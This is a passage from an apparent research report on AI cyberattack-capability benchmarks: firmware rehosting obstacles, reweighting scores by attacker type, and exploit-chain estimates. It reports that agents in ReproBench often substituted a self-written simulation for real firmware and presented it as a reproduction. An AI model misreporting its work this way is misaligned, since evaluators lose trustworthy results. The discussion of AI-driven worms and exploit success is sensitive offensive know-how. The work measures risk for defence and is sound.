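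The other three benchmarks consist mainly of memory errors, which are rare in RondoDox's attacks and were rare in the older botnet malware too.

#### Commercial spyware vendors

V8 accounts for five of Intellexa's 15 known zero-days, so ExploitGym and ExploitBench test a component that matters to spyware vendors. Both would count as "near" for Intellexa if the cut-off were a third instead of half. That cut-off would be too generous, because both benchmarks run V8 by itself in a small test program on a Linux machine, while on a phone a V8 exploit is usually only the first step of a chain.

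ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks resemble a later step in attacks on Android phones, which run on the Linux kernel. But the benchmark's kernels are for ordinary computers, and no task requires the agent to combine a V8 exploit with a kernel exploit. Wang and colleagues list Android, iOS and Windows among the targets ExploitGym does not cover.

The ordinary programs in CyberGym and ExploitGym include software that decodes images and video, similar to the Samsung library that attackers exploited through image files. CyberGym gets only a partial mark because its agents crash the program but do not go on to exploit it. The web benchmarks are absent because phones do not normally host websites that attackers could break into.

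### Realistic targets without a named attacker

Some researchers call their evaluations realistic because the vulnerabilities in them are common in real networks. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. They built an isolated network of 33 machines and planted what they call "common, real-world vulnerabilities". In 15 seven-day runs, the worm on average gained elevated access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20.

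The network included Windows machines and internet-connected devices, which the five benchmarks lack. The experiment is good evidence that a worm using a freely available model can spread through a network with this mix of weaknesses. But Guan and colleagues do not match the mix to a particular attacker. Ransomware crews or spies may not usually exploit a weakness that is common in company networks, and the worm's success rate could be quite different with the bugs they usually exploit.

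Choosing targets from CISA's catalogue would be better in one way, because there is evidence of attacks on every entry, but it wouldn't establish who the attackers were. Of 33 entries picked at random for a test network, about seven would have a known ransomware link, and the rest could include Chrome bugs exploited by spyware vendors, router bugs exploited by botnets and a Windows flaw from 2008. A model's average success on that network would be a poor guide to how much it could help any one of these attackers.

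## Closed-source appliances and firmware that containers cannot reproduce

The firewalls, VPN gateways and home routers missing from all five benchmarks run firmware, the software that a manufacturer builds into a device. For several reasons, researchers usually can't put firmware in a container and start identical copies of it.

### Seven obstacles

First, a container can't reproduce an appliance's kernel. It uses the kernel of the computer it runs on, so a bug in the appliance's own kernel doesn't exist in the container. Researchers can instead try rehosting, which means running the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's hardware, but they often leave out the original kernel there too. *FirmCure* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common shortcuts. One replaces the device's kernel with a similar ready-made one and keeps the rest of the software. The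 other runs a single program from the device and passes its requests to the host computer's kernel. Both shortcuts get more devices running, but researchers can't use either to test a bug in the original kernel.

Firmware is also often built for processors other than the x86 ones in most servers. Home routers, for example, usually have MIPS or ARM processors. An emulator can translate between processor types, but only if it is configured correctly. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a WAVLINK device's kernel crashed at startup because the emulator's processor settings were wrong.

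Many devices keep their settings in NVRAM, memory that holds its contents without power. The settings can include network addresses and whether the web server should start. A firmware file from the manufacturer's website doesn't contain what was in a particular device's memory, so a program may fail to find its settings and quit. Missing hardware causes similar problems. The firmware of one TP-Link camera in Hong and colleagues' table waits forever for a file that never appears in the emulator.

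Some manufacturers encrypt the firmware they publish. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on reproducing known firmware bugs. For one encrypted D-Link image, only 4 of 15 attempts used the right decryption tool. For another D-Link router, the successful attempts needed a key that somebody had recovered from a related model.

Old firmware versions become unavailable. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) started from a public list of 10,913 firmware images and found that 880 of the download links, or 8 percent, no longer worked. Benchmarks need the versions with known vulnerabilities, which manufacturers have good reason to withdraw.

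Benchmark developers could avoid dead links by storing copies, if they have the right to share them. There is little public evidence on whether they would. *SoK* (2026), a study of firmware for small embedded chips, relies partly on a collection that its owners provided under a non-disclosure agreement. It publishes details that help other researchers get the images from the original sources, rather than the images themselves. This is only one research collection, and manufacturers' licences may be looser or stricter, so benchmark developers would have to check the terms for every product.

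The last obstacle is the lack of source code. The CyberGym and ExploitGym teams rebuilt old versions of programs, which researchers can't easily do without the source. Selection rules often exclude closed products from the start. For example, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, found 744 candidates in a database of bugs in public code repositories, which could not have included a closed-source firewall. They dropped large projects, then kept only the 80 bugs in web applications for which they could get the full source code of the vulnerable version.

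### Enterprise appliances, home routers and phones

These obstacles affect some products more than others. In the table below, only the judgements about home routers rest on large tests. The others are inferences from how the products work.

| Obstacle | Enterprise appliance sold as a virtual machine | Home router | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own kernel | Small, because the virtual machine includes it | Large | Large |
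| Different processor | Usually none | Large | Small on an ARM computer |
| Settings and parts in hardware | Probably small | Large | Large |
| Encrypted or signed software | Varies | Varies | Large |
| Limits on sharing copies | Probably large | Unclear | Unclear |
| Withdrawn versions | Probably large | Moderate | Unclear |
| No source code | Large | Large, though some parts are open | Moderate on Android, large on iPhones |

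A MikroTik router bug in ReproBench is the best evidence that virtual machines remove much of the difficulty. MikroTik offers a virtual-machine edition of its router software. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each started that edition and confirmed the bug in all three attempts, although GPT-5.5 reproduced none of the other 29 bugs. This suggests that evaluators could test agents on at least some corporate appliances without solving rehosting. But MikroTik's software was easy to get, and another company might offer its virtual edition only to paying customers, or only in the latest version.

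Enterprise appliance models that exist only as hardware are more like home routers. They may have custom network chips, and they are more expensive to buy for a test. A virtual edition of the same product can replace them if the bug is in software that both editions share, such as the login page, but not if the bug is in a hardware driver.

As extra protection, phones check their software for the manufacturer's signature. In *Relocate and Emulate*, Sutter, Kehrer and colleagues (2026) took firmware from 184 Android phones and moved the manufacturers' system programs and apps into an Android emulator. They had to rebuild the system and re-sign the moved parts, or the integrity checks would have stopped it from starting. Most of the resulting systems started.

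Their method covers only what they call the application layer. The kernel and the software that controls the phone's hardware come from the emulator, so the method can't reproduce the graphics and kernel steps of the Android exploit chains that Charrier and colleagues describe. It might reproduce attacks like the one on Samsung's image library, because the library is part of a system app. But a memory corruption exploit depends on exactly how memory is laid out, which could differ in the emulator. The method also depends on Android's public source code, so researchers can't simply repeat it for iPhones.

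### Getting router firmware to run

Shen and colleagues ran the largest recent test of rehosting. Their system, FirmPilot, uses several AI agents to repair the environment that firmware needs. It first starts the firmware in an emulator and records the error messages. One agent searches the web for information about the device, and another prioritizes the repairs. Three more agents then propose changes to the startup files, the NVRAM settings and the network configuration. FirmPilot restarts the firmware and checks whether the changes helped. It makes up to three rounds of repairs within 40 minutes.

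They compared it with FirmAE, an older tool that applies fixed rules, on the 10,033 images they could still download:

| Result | FirmAE | FirmPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Device answers on the network | 39.30% | 71.93% |
| Web service is reachable | 25.49% | 52.39% |
| Average number of services detected per image | 0.86 | 1.62 |

FirmPilot roughly doubled FirmAE's share of images with a reachable web service on the larger collection, but raised it only from 79.4 to 82.2 percent on a smaller collection of 1,122 images that FirmAE's own developers had used. FirmAE's rules suit the smaller collection well, so its 79.4 percent is weak evidence of how it performs on router firmware in general. The rates in a new benchmark would probably be closer to those for the larger collection.

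Success also varied by manufacturer. FirmPilot reached a web service on about 70 percent of the TP-Link and ASUS images, 30 percent of D-Link's and 13 percent of AVM's. A benchmark that includes only images that run would therefore underrepresent D-Link devices relative to the full collection. This matters because D-Link has more entries than most vendors on Trend Micro's list for the RondoDox botnet.

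Stored settings were one of the biggest obstacles. When Shen and colleagues replaced the agent that reconstructs NVRAM with standard default values, 2,003 of the 5,256 successful images lost their web service. One ASUS router needed 198 reconstructed settings. The order of fixes mattered even more, since replacing the planning agent with a fixed schedule lost 2,472 images.

Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, did much worse than FirmPilot. Given the same images and time limit but not FirmPilot's specialised tools, it reached a web service on only 5.43 percent of the images. However, it succeeded with 231 images that FirmPilot couldn't get running, so some of FirmPilot's failures are due to FirmPilot itself and not to the firmware.

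Hong and colleagues report a higher rate, with a responsive service on 19 of 21 images, but their sample is tiny and they use a different test of success. Their result suggests that a team that needs only a few dozen targets can get most of them running with enough effort on each.

### A reachable service is not yet a faithful target

In Shen and colleagues' test, an image counts as having a reachable web service if it gives any understandable answer to a request for its front page, including a login prompt or a redirect. An image can therefore pass even if the vulnerable function is on a page that never loads or in a different program that never started.

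Repairs can also change whether the firmware is exploitable. FirmPilot's reconstructed settings include thousands that control logins and access. If a guess turns off a permission check that real devices have on, an agent could get in without exploiting anything, and a benchmark would record a successful authentication bypass. Turning on a check that real devices have off could make a real bug impossible to reach. For one Tenda router, Hong and colleagues list patching instructions while the program runs as a possible repair. A patch near the vulnerable code could remove or add a bug.

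Besides checking the front page, Shen and colleagues ran a tool with attacks for known router bugs on all 5,256 images with a web service. It reported 65 successes involving a known vulnerability. Manual checks confirmed 30 known-vulnerability findings and 163 cases of weak or exposed logins. The 30 findings are good evidence that some rehosted devices behave realistically enough to attack, but weak evidence about the rest, because the tool covers only 33 types of attack and most of the images probably don't have any of those bugs.

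Crashes are even harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues sent unusual input to the rehosted services and recorded possible crashes on 1,565 images. A program might have crashed because the input triggered a real bug or because the emulator lacked hardware the program needed. The remaining challenges listed in *SoK* include checking that rehosted firmware behaves like the real device and diagnosing bugs correctly in an emulator.

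A benchmark needs a stricter test for each target. The researchers should confirm that a known exploit works against the rehosted vulnerable version and fails against the patched version. Ideally, they would also try it on one physical device. Passing the first two checks shows that the bug is present, but an emulator may still lack the defences or timing that would make the bug harder to exploit on the device.

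### What happened when agents had to build the target

He and colleagues made reconstruction part of the task. They gave each agent only a CVE number. Without a physical device, the agent had to find and download the right firmware, unpack it, identify the vulnerable program, get it running and trigger the bug.

They chose 30 firmware CVEs out of 696, with ten buffer overflows, ten command injections and ten authentication bypasses. Twenty-two of the 30 are in routers and only one is in a firewall, so the results are more relevant to botnets than to ransomware crews or spies. All 30 had firmware that someone could obtain and plenty of public information, which probably made them easier than a random selection. Five models each made three attempts at every CVE, for a total of 450 runs:

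| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted a simulation for the real firmware | 204 | 45.3% |
| Could not get the real program working | 93 | 20.7% |
| Could not obtain the right firmware | 75 | 16.7% |
| Could not unpack it or used the wrong files | 36 | 8.0% |
| Technical failure of the test system | 15 | 3.3% |
| Triggered the bug in the real firmware | 16 | 3.6% |
| Unaccounted for | 11 | 2.4% |

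In the most common outcome, the agent wrote its own small program with the same kind of bug, attacked it and presented the result as a reproduction. For a command injection in a router's web page, this could be a short Python server that runs whatever command it receives. The attack works, but it doesn't test the router. A benchmark that accepted the agents' reports, or graded only whether an exploit worked on whatever the agent had running, could count many of these 204 runs as successes. He and colleagues gave these runs no credit for the last two stages.

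Many agents never tried to get the real firmware. For one Xiaomi bug, the agent checked the manufacturer's download server in only one of 15 attempts, and it found the firmware there. In the other 14, the agent assumed the firmware was unavailable and wrote an imitation server. The agents lacked persistence more than hacking skill, and different instructions might partly fix this.

With the real firmware, 8 of the 150 combinations of model and CVE (5.3 percent) succeeded in at least one of three attempts. GLM-5.2 accounted for five of the eight. The successes covered only five CVEs, all in routers. He and colleagues conclude that success is possible only when the device has the same type of processor as the test computer, but their results seem to contradict this, because GLM-5.2 also triggered bugs in Tenda and D-Link firmware through an emulator.

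These figures probably understate what agents could do. The average run cost $0.89, and GPT-5.5's runs averaged only four minutes. An attempt by Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost more than 200 times as much. Records of the agents' actions are also missing for 81 of the 450 runs. He et al. attribute this to technical problems, but their failure analysis lists only 15 runs with such problems. If none of the 81 runs involved a simulation, the share of simulations among the other 369 would be 55 percent instead of 45 percent. Records are missing for 35 of GPT-5.5's 90 runs, so its low ranking is especially uncertain.

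### Failure to build and failure to exploit

The 5.3 percent combines two abilities that matter differently to an attacker:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{target runs}) \times P(\text{bug triggered} \mid \text{target runs})$$

In 11 of the 150 combinations (about 7 percent), the best attempt got nearly full marks for getting the real program running. In 8 of those 11 (about 73 percent), it also got nearly full marks for triggering the bug. Most failures therefore occurred at the setup stage, before the agent had a program to attack.

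An attacker can avoid that part by buying the device. A botnet operator needs only a cheap router, and a state espionage group can easily afford a corporate firewall. If the device runs the vulnerable version, the first probability is close to 1, and a score of 5.3 percent would be far too low an estimate of how often the agent could help.

Using 73 percent instead would be a mistake. The 11 combinations are probably the easiest, because firmware that starts without much trouble may also be easier to attack. They involve only a handful of CVEs, some of which had public exploits that the agents could adapt. The agents also didn't always have to take control of a device, since a crash was enough evidence for a buffer overflow. A fair test would give agents working devices for all 30 CVEs and measure how many they could exploit.

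Agents can also look for bugs without running the firmware. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system of AI agents read the files in firmware images, following outside input from scripts to compiled programs. It identified 1,802 vulnerabilities, with 71 percent precision, so about three in ten of its reports were false alarms. An attacker with a real device could test the reports and discard the wrong ones, so even an agent that fails every rehosting task could be useful to them.

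### Compiled programs without source code

In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) isolate one of the obstacles, the lack of source code. They took 100 bugs in 53 open-source projects, mostly from the archives behind CyberGym, and compiled the vulnerable and patched versions of each program. They stripped out the names and other labels that help people understand compiled code. The agent gets both versions but no source code or description of the bug. It has to work out what the patch changed, write an input that triggers the bug, and take control of a running copy of the vulnerable program.

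| Agent and model | Triggered the bug | Exploited the program | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 |

This is good evidence that closed code alone doesn't stop current agents from finding memory errors when they have a patch to study. The patch helped a lot. In a subset of 20 tasks, Codex succeeded on five with the patched version and two without it. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few tasks, but the agents' records also suggest that the patch helped. In 17 of the 26 successful attempts across the three agents, differences between the two versions led directly to the bug that the agent exploited.

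Codex's 20 percent is close to the 23 percent of ExploitGym tasks in which GPT-5.5 retrieved the flag, through any bug, with defences off. The two figures do not show how much hiding the source code matters, because GPT-5.6 is a newer model, had a much larger budget and attempted different tasks. To measure the effect of source code, researchers would have to give the same model the same bugs with and without it.

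CyberBinGym is only partial evidence about real appliances. Its programs have no special hardware, stored settings or encryption. Wijayadi and colleagues also needed the source code to build two versions of each program, one without memory checks for the agent and one with them for grading. They couldn't do this for a commercial firewall. Their main test also left out common defences. With these turned on, Codex succeeded with only two of the 20 programs it had previously exploited, though chance or technical failures may explain some of the difference.

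All 100 bugs are memory errors, while many appliance flaws are injections or missing permission checks. In the results from He and colleagues, agents averaged 3.1 out of 15 at locating authentication bypasses, against 7.1 for buffer overflows. A missing check, unlike a dangerous copying function, has no name that an agent can search for. But once an agent has found an injection bug, it can usually exploit it without the long work of turning a crash into control. Codex's 88 percent may therefore overestimate its ability to find typical appliance bugs, and its 20 percent may underestimate its ability to exploit those it finds.

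### A patch without a CVE

Even with a perfect emulator, researchers who pick tasks from a list of CVEs would miss the deserialization bug in the SonicWall exploit that Charrier and colleagues describe, because SonicWall patched it without a CVE. They might notice such a fix in an open-source project's public commit history, but with a closed appliance they would have to compare two compiled versions, as the agents do in CyberBinGym.

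The silent fix of March 2024 also makes it easy to build the wrong target. SonicWall didn't patch the login bypass used in the first step until January 2025, so a team trying to reproduce the whole exploit might install a version from late 2024, which public records list as vulnerable. That version would have the login bypass but not the deserialization bug, so the second step would fail, and someone might conclude that the AI agent couldn't exploit the appliance. The team would need a version from before March 2024, a cutoff that no CVE lists.

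Attackers benefit when a vendor fixes a vulnerability without saying so, because owners have less reason to install an update that doesn't mention a security problem. An agent that is good at comparing versions could find many of these bugs. A benchmark built from pairs of appliance versions could measure this ability, which one built from CVEs can't.

### Possible remedies

#### Hardware labs

Evaluators could buy the devices. This removes the problems of kernels, processors, stored settings and encryption, because the device runs its own software. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of program analysis methods, confirms that keeping real hardware in the test gives the most faithful results, while methods without hardware are easier to scale.

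An evaluation need not be very large. The 450 attempts by He and colleagues would take 900 hours at ExploitGym's limit of two hours each. A lab with one of each of the 30 products could run 30 attempts at a time and finish in 30 hours, plus the time to reset the devices. The resets could be the hardest part, since a failed exploit may leave a device unable to start, and a successful one may leave changes that help the next agent. The lab would also need devices that still run the vulnerable version or can be downgraded to it. Outside researchers would have to buy the same equipment to repeat the test.

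#### Licensed virtual appliances

For corporate firewalls and VPN gateways, virtual editions are probably the best place to start. Evaluators can restore a virtual machine to its original state in seconds and, if the licence allows it, run many copies. They could publish the exact version, the file's digital fingerprint and the setup instructions, and let other teams get their own copies. Old versions may again be hard to get, so it would be safer to collect each version when it comes out, before anybody knows which ones are vulnerable.

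#### Private test sets

A government institute or an AI developer could keep a private collection of appliances. It wouldn't need to redistribute the software, and the tasks would stay out of models' training data. But outsiders would have to trust the results, which is a serious drawback when nearly half of the runs in a test like ReproBench ended with a convincing imitation. The evaluator could reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers examine the targets and the agents' actions under a non-disclosure agreement.

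#### Open-source stand-ins

The easiest substitute is open-source software with the same class of bug. For example, in *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) used IoTGoat and Metasploitable, two deliberately insecure practice systems, to test AI agents that attack internet-connected devices. Anyone can download and run these systems, but models have probably seen many guides to them in training, so success on them is weak evidence that an agent could break into an unfamiliar commercial product.

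Simple stand-ins could also be too easy because they have fewer connected parts than a real appliance, which usually has a web server, a login system and background programs that depend on each other. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that agents did reasonably well on bugs in single code libraries but consistently failed on services with several connected parts, even with the source code.

A better stand-in would be a complete open-source administration system with an injection bug or a missing permission check, compiled and stripped like the programs in CyberBinGym. Some web software would be unsuitable because it is written in languages that developers normally distribute as readable text. Evaluators should then test the same agents on a few real appliances to see how well the stand-ins predict the results. If agents exploited 60 percent of the stand-ins but only two of ten real VPN gateways,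 the stand-ins would be poor predictors, and the appliances would still belong in the uncovered share. If the two rates were close for several models, evaluators could use the stand-ins for routine tests and the expensive hardware only occasionally.

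## How the choice of attacker changes a benchmark result

An overall benchmark score is already a weighted average. Claude Mythos Preview's 17.5 percent on ExploitGym combines success rates of about 21 percent on ordinary programs, 21 percent on V8 and 6 percent on the Linux kernel, and each rate counts in proportion to the number of tasks of that kind. Reweighting replaces those proportions with an attacker's. If $p(c)$ is the share of category $c$ in the attacker's reference distribution and $s(c)$ is the model's success rate on the benchmark's tasks in that category, the reweighted score is

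$$S_p = \sum_c p(c)\, s(c)$$

A school does the same calculation when it counts coursework as a third of a grade and the exam as two thirds. Changing these weights may change which pupil comes top, even if every pupil's marks stay the same.

The formula assumes that the benchmark has tasks in every category of the attacker's distribution, because otherwise there is no success rate to multiply. This assumption fails for firewalls and home routers, which are hard to put in a container. The formula also assumes that, within each category, the benchmark's bugs are about as hard for the model as the attacker's bugs. This can be false even when the benchmark's categories match the attacker's exactly.

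### Two models change places

Suppose a spyware vendor's exploitation is one third browser bugs and two thirds kernel bugs. These weights are invented, though they roughly fit a vendor whose chains start in the browser and then need two more exploits in the operating system. The success rates are the ones that Wang and colleagues measured with standard defences off:

| Software | Invented weight | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
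|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 1/3 | 20.5% | 14.6% |
| Linux kernel | 2/3 | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Reweighted score | | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Original score | | 17.5% | 13.4% |

Claude Mythos Preview leads by four points on the benchmark's own mix and trails by one and a half on this one. Its score falls sharply because its weak kernel results now count about three times as much. GPT-5.5's score hardly changes because its success rates on all three kinds of software are between 11 and 15 percent. Reweighting can change a model's score by at most the total variation distance between the two mixes, multiplied by the gap between the model's success rates in its best and worst categories. Here the distance is 0.58, so Claude Mythos Preview's score could change by up to 8.3 points and GPT-5.5's by up to 1.9.

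Claude Mythos Preview scores 5.9 points higher than GPT-5.5 on V8 and 5.2 points lower on the kernel. For an attacker who exploits only browsers and kernels, the two models therefore tie when kernel bugs make up about 53 percent of the exploited vulnerabilities (5.9 / (5.9 + 5.2)), and GPT-5.5 ranks first above that share.

A real vendor could easily fall on either side of that threshold. Ten of Intellexa's 15 known zero-days are in browsers. If the other five are counted as kernel bugs, the closest available category, Claude Mythos Preview leads again, by 15.8 to 13.5 percent.

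The kernel results (22 successes against 12) are also statistically weak. If these were two separate samples, equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. A bug-by-bug comparison would be better because both models attempted the same tasks, but it requires knowing how many kernel bugs both exploited. The evidence for a real difference would be weaker (a p-value of about 0.12) if they exploited no bugs in common, and strong (about 0.002) if GPT-5.5 exploited all 12 of the other model's bugs and ten more. The reweighted lead of 1.5 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −3 to +6 points, if the two models' results are independent.

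With standard defences on, the reversal disappears. The same invented weights give Claude Mythos Preview 4.1 percent and GPT-5.5 3.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 would lead only if kernel bugs made up about three quarters of the mix. This version is more relevant to a spyware vendor because phones have their defences on, but it depends on very few successes (3 and 8 on the kernel). The example shows that the choice of attacker can change which model looks more dangerous, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 would help spyware vendors more.

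The order matters less to an attacker who can use both models, because each exploited many bugs that the other did not. Together they exploited 186 of the 898 bugs, or 21 percent.

Newer models score much higher. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists public results on a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 293 bugs and Claude Mythos 5 exploited 247. It gives only totals for these two models, so their results can't be reweighted for different attackers.

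The ranking of AI models can also reverse between bug classes. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave several AI agents the same 209 publicly disclosed memory bugs, with crash diagnostics, and asked them to reproduce each bug's visible effects. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 167 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 161. Opus 4.7 did better on use-after-free bugs (20 of 20, against 14) but worse on out-of-bounds reads (88 of 113, against 97). An attacker who mostly targets browsers and kernels, where use-after-free bugs are common, would therefore rank the two models differently from one who needs out-of-bounds reads to leak data.

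### When reweighting changes little

The CyberBinGym benchmark allows a test with real weights. When Wijayadi and colleagues chose its 100 tasks, they compared them with CVE records from 2021 to 2025, sorted into the same six classes of memory error. They deliberately included more of the rare classes than the records contain:

| Class of memory error | Share of tasks | Share of CVEs | Codex with GPT-5.6 | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 |
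|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds | 40% | 68.0% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Use after release | 20% | 15.2% | 30% | 5% |
| Invalid pointer | 15% | 12.3% | 53% | 13% |
| Invalid release | 10% | 1.7% | 10% | 0% |
| Missing initialization | 9% | 1.0% | 11% | 0% |
| Wrong type | 6% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Reweighting the classes to match the CVE shares lowers Codex's score from 20 to about 18.2 percent and raises Claude Code's from 6 to about 7.5 percent, so Codex still scores higher. Codex's success rates range from 0 to 53 percent across the classes, so its score could have changed by up to 15 points. It fell by only about 1.8 because the extra weight on out-of-bounds errors added 2.8 points, which offset part of the 4.6 points lost from the other classes.

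These CVE shares cover all recorded vulnerabilities, including many that nobody attacked, so they are not any attacker's reference distribution. But they show that a mismatch between a benchmark and an attacker isn't enough to dismiss a score. A critic also needs the model's success rate in each category, so benchmark developers would need to publish those rates as well as the total.

### Harder and easier bugs in the same category

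Success rates on ExploitBench's V8 bugs differ greatly between models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Claude Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 bugs to run its own code. This count includes runs in which the test system prompted the model to keep working. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* gives GPT-5.5's result as two.

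Combining these V8 rates with ExploitGym's kernel rates, using the same invented weights, gives Claude Mythos Preview 21 percent and GPT-5.5 9 percent. GPT-5.5 would lead only if kernel bugs made up about 90 percent or more of the weight. Combining the benchmarks isn't a sound way to score a model, because their test conditions differ. But both calculations use the same attacker weights, so the results differ only because of which V8 bugs the researchers chose and how they tested the models.

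Selecting tasks can distort a category's success rate even within one benchmark. To save money, Wang, Guo and colleagues ran their own system, a team of agents based on GLM-5.3, on only 485 ExploitGym tasks that their security experts had picked. It exploited 17 of 25 kernel bugs and 44 of 72 V8 bugs. With the spyware-like weights, these rates give a score of 66 percent, six times Claude Mythos Preview's. If the system would have failed every task the experts left out, its score would be about 14 percent, based on the benchmark's original task numbers. Its score on the full benchmark would probably be between the two, but reweighting can't determine it.

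Real attackers also select their bugs, which is one reason ExploitGym's rates are probably too low for them. But the rates could also be too high for an attacker such as a spyware vendor, which would be attacking Android's kernels instead of the ones in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues note that a different kernel version or configuration can require a different exploitation strategy.

### Exploit chains need products

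A reweighted score estimates how many of an attacker's bugs a model could exploit one at a time. For an exploit chain, where every step must work, the success rates of the steps have to be multiplied:

$$P(\text{chain}) = s(\text{browser}) \times s(\text{kernel})$$

Multiplying ExploitGym's two rates gives about 1.3 percent for Claude Mythos Preview (20.5 percent of 6.2 percent) and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Averaging them instead gives about 13 percent for either model, roughly eight to ten times as high, and puts Claude Mythos Preview slightly ahead. With defences on, the products fall to about 0.14 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.07 percent for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order, although both figures depend on a handful of kernel successes.

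Multiplying the two rates assumes that the model is just as likely to succeed with the kernel bug whether or not it succeeds with the browser bug. Without that assumption, the chain rate could be anywhere from zero, if the model never succeeded with both bugs, to the lower of the two rates, if it succeeded with the harder bug only when it also succeeded with the other. The lower rate is 6.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5.

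The product of the success rates may be too high or too low. A browser exploit may leave the attacker inside a sandbox that blocks access to the part of the kernel with the bug, so two exploits that work separately can fail together. Most phone chains also need a step between the browser and the kernel, for which ExploitGym has no tasks. Including that step's success rate can only lower the product.

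A vendor, however, can choose among several bugs. Suppose it has ten browser bugs and ten kernel bugs and needs one working exploit of each kind. If attempts at different bugs are independent, Claude Mythos Preview has about a 90 percent chance of exploiting at least one browser bug and a 47 percent chance of exploiting at least one kernel bug, which gives it about a 43 percent chance of doing both. The same calculation gives 56 percent for GPT-5.5. So even if a model can chain only 1 or 2 percent of random pairs, a vendor with enough bugs can have a good chance of building a chain, provided the exploits work together.

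Repeated attempts at the same bug help less than they would if each attempt were independent. On 20 CyberBinGym tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues found that Codex exploited 11.7 percent of the programs with one attempt, 20 percent with two and 25 percent with three. If every attempt had an independent 11.7 percent chance of success, Codex would have reached 31 percent with three. The figures are rough because there were so few tasks, but they fit the explanation that some bugs are hard for the model every time.

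The choice of bugs can matter more than the independence assumption. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 Windows kernel patches, it built 8 full chains that took an ordinary user account to complete control of the system. If each chain came from a different patch, multiplying these rates gives about 17 percent, compared with 1.3 percent using ExploitGym's rates. The 17 percent isn't an estimate for a spyware vendor either, because phone spyware doesn't usually attack Firefox or Windows and these were separate tests. But the 1.3 percent is probably not a ceiling on what the model could do.

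### Categories with no tasks

If a benchmark has no tasks for part of an attacker's distribution, the model's success rate there could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Let $U$ be the uncovered share and $S$ the model's score on the covered part, weighted for that attacker. The score for the whole distribution must then satisfy

$$(1-U)\,S \;\le\; S_p \;\le\; (1-U)\,S + U$$

Suppose the benchmark has no tasks for exactly half of an espionage distribution, which is roughly the share of edge devices and security appliances among the state-exploited zero-days in Google's data. If the model succeeds on 17.5 percent of the other half, its true score on the whole distribution could be as low as 8.7 percent, if it always fails against the appliances, or as high as 58.7 percent, if it always succeeds.

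The range is 50 points wide because the uncovered share is 50 percent. Reweighting the covered half can shift the range but can't narrow it, and adding thousands of V8 tasks wouldn't narrow it either. A second model that scores 13.4 percent on the covered half has a range of 6.7 to 56.7 percent. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the benchmark can't show which model would help this attacker more.

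Leaving out the missing half and reporting 17.5 percent would assume that the model does as well against firewalls as it does against video libraries and kernels, and there is no evidence for that. David Brumley, one of ExploitBench's developers, told Infosecurity Magazine that his team's results for Chrome would not necessarily carry over to web applications. Results for libraries and kernels may not carry over to appliances either.

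Even a perfect benchmark score can be weak evidence of how well a system would exploit the vulnerabilities that some attackers use. Wang, Guo and colleagues' system, using the GLM-5.2 model, exploited all 40 bugs in CVE-Bench when given descriptions of them. Trend Micro's list for the RondoDox botnet has 50 entries with a known product, and 47 of them are for routers, cameras and other devices that CVE-Bench doesn't contain. Even if CVE-Bench fully represents the other three, which are for server software, a perfect score shows only that the system's success rate on those 50 entries would be between 6 and 100 percent.

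Adding a few tasks in the missing category would narrow the range much more than adding many tasks elsewhere. Suppose evaluators in the espionage example tested the model on 20 representative firewalls and VPN gateways and it broke into five. The 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate on these devices would be about 9 to 49 percent, and the range for the whole distribution would shrink from 50 percentage points to about 20 (13 to 33 percent). This calculation still ignores the smaller uncertainty in the covered half.

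Evaluators who can't test any appliances could narrow the range by assumption, for example by asking experts for the highest success rate they consider plausible. If the experts say 40 percent, the upper end falls from 58.7 to 28.7 percent. The narrower range is only as reliable as the experts' guess, so evaluators should report the range both with and without it.

### How many tasks still count

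Reweighting also makes a score less precise, because the tasks with large weights do most of the work. Kish's effective sample size, a formula from survey statistics, estimates how many equally weighted tasks would give about the same precision. If $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the spyware-like mix, each of the 185 V8 tasks gets a weight of one third divided by 185, each of the 193 kernel tasks gets two thirds divided by 193, and the 520 ordinary programs get zero. The formula reduces ExploitGym's 898 tasks to the equivalent of about 344. Most of the reduction comes from dropping the ordinary programs, which leaves 378 tasks. Giving each kernel task about twice the weight of a V8 task removes the equivalent of another 34.

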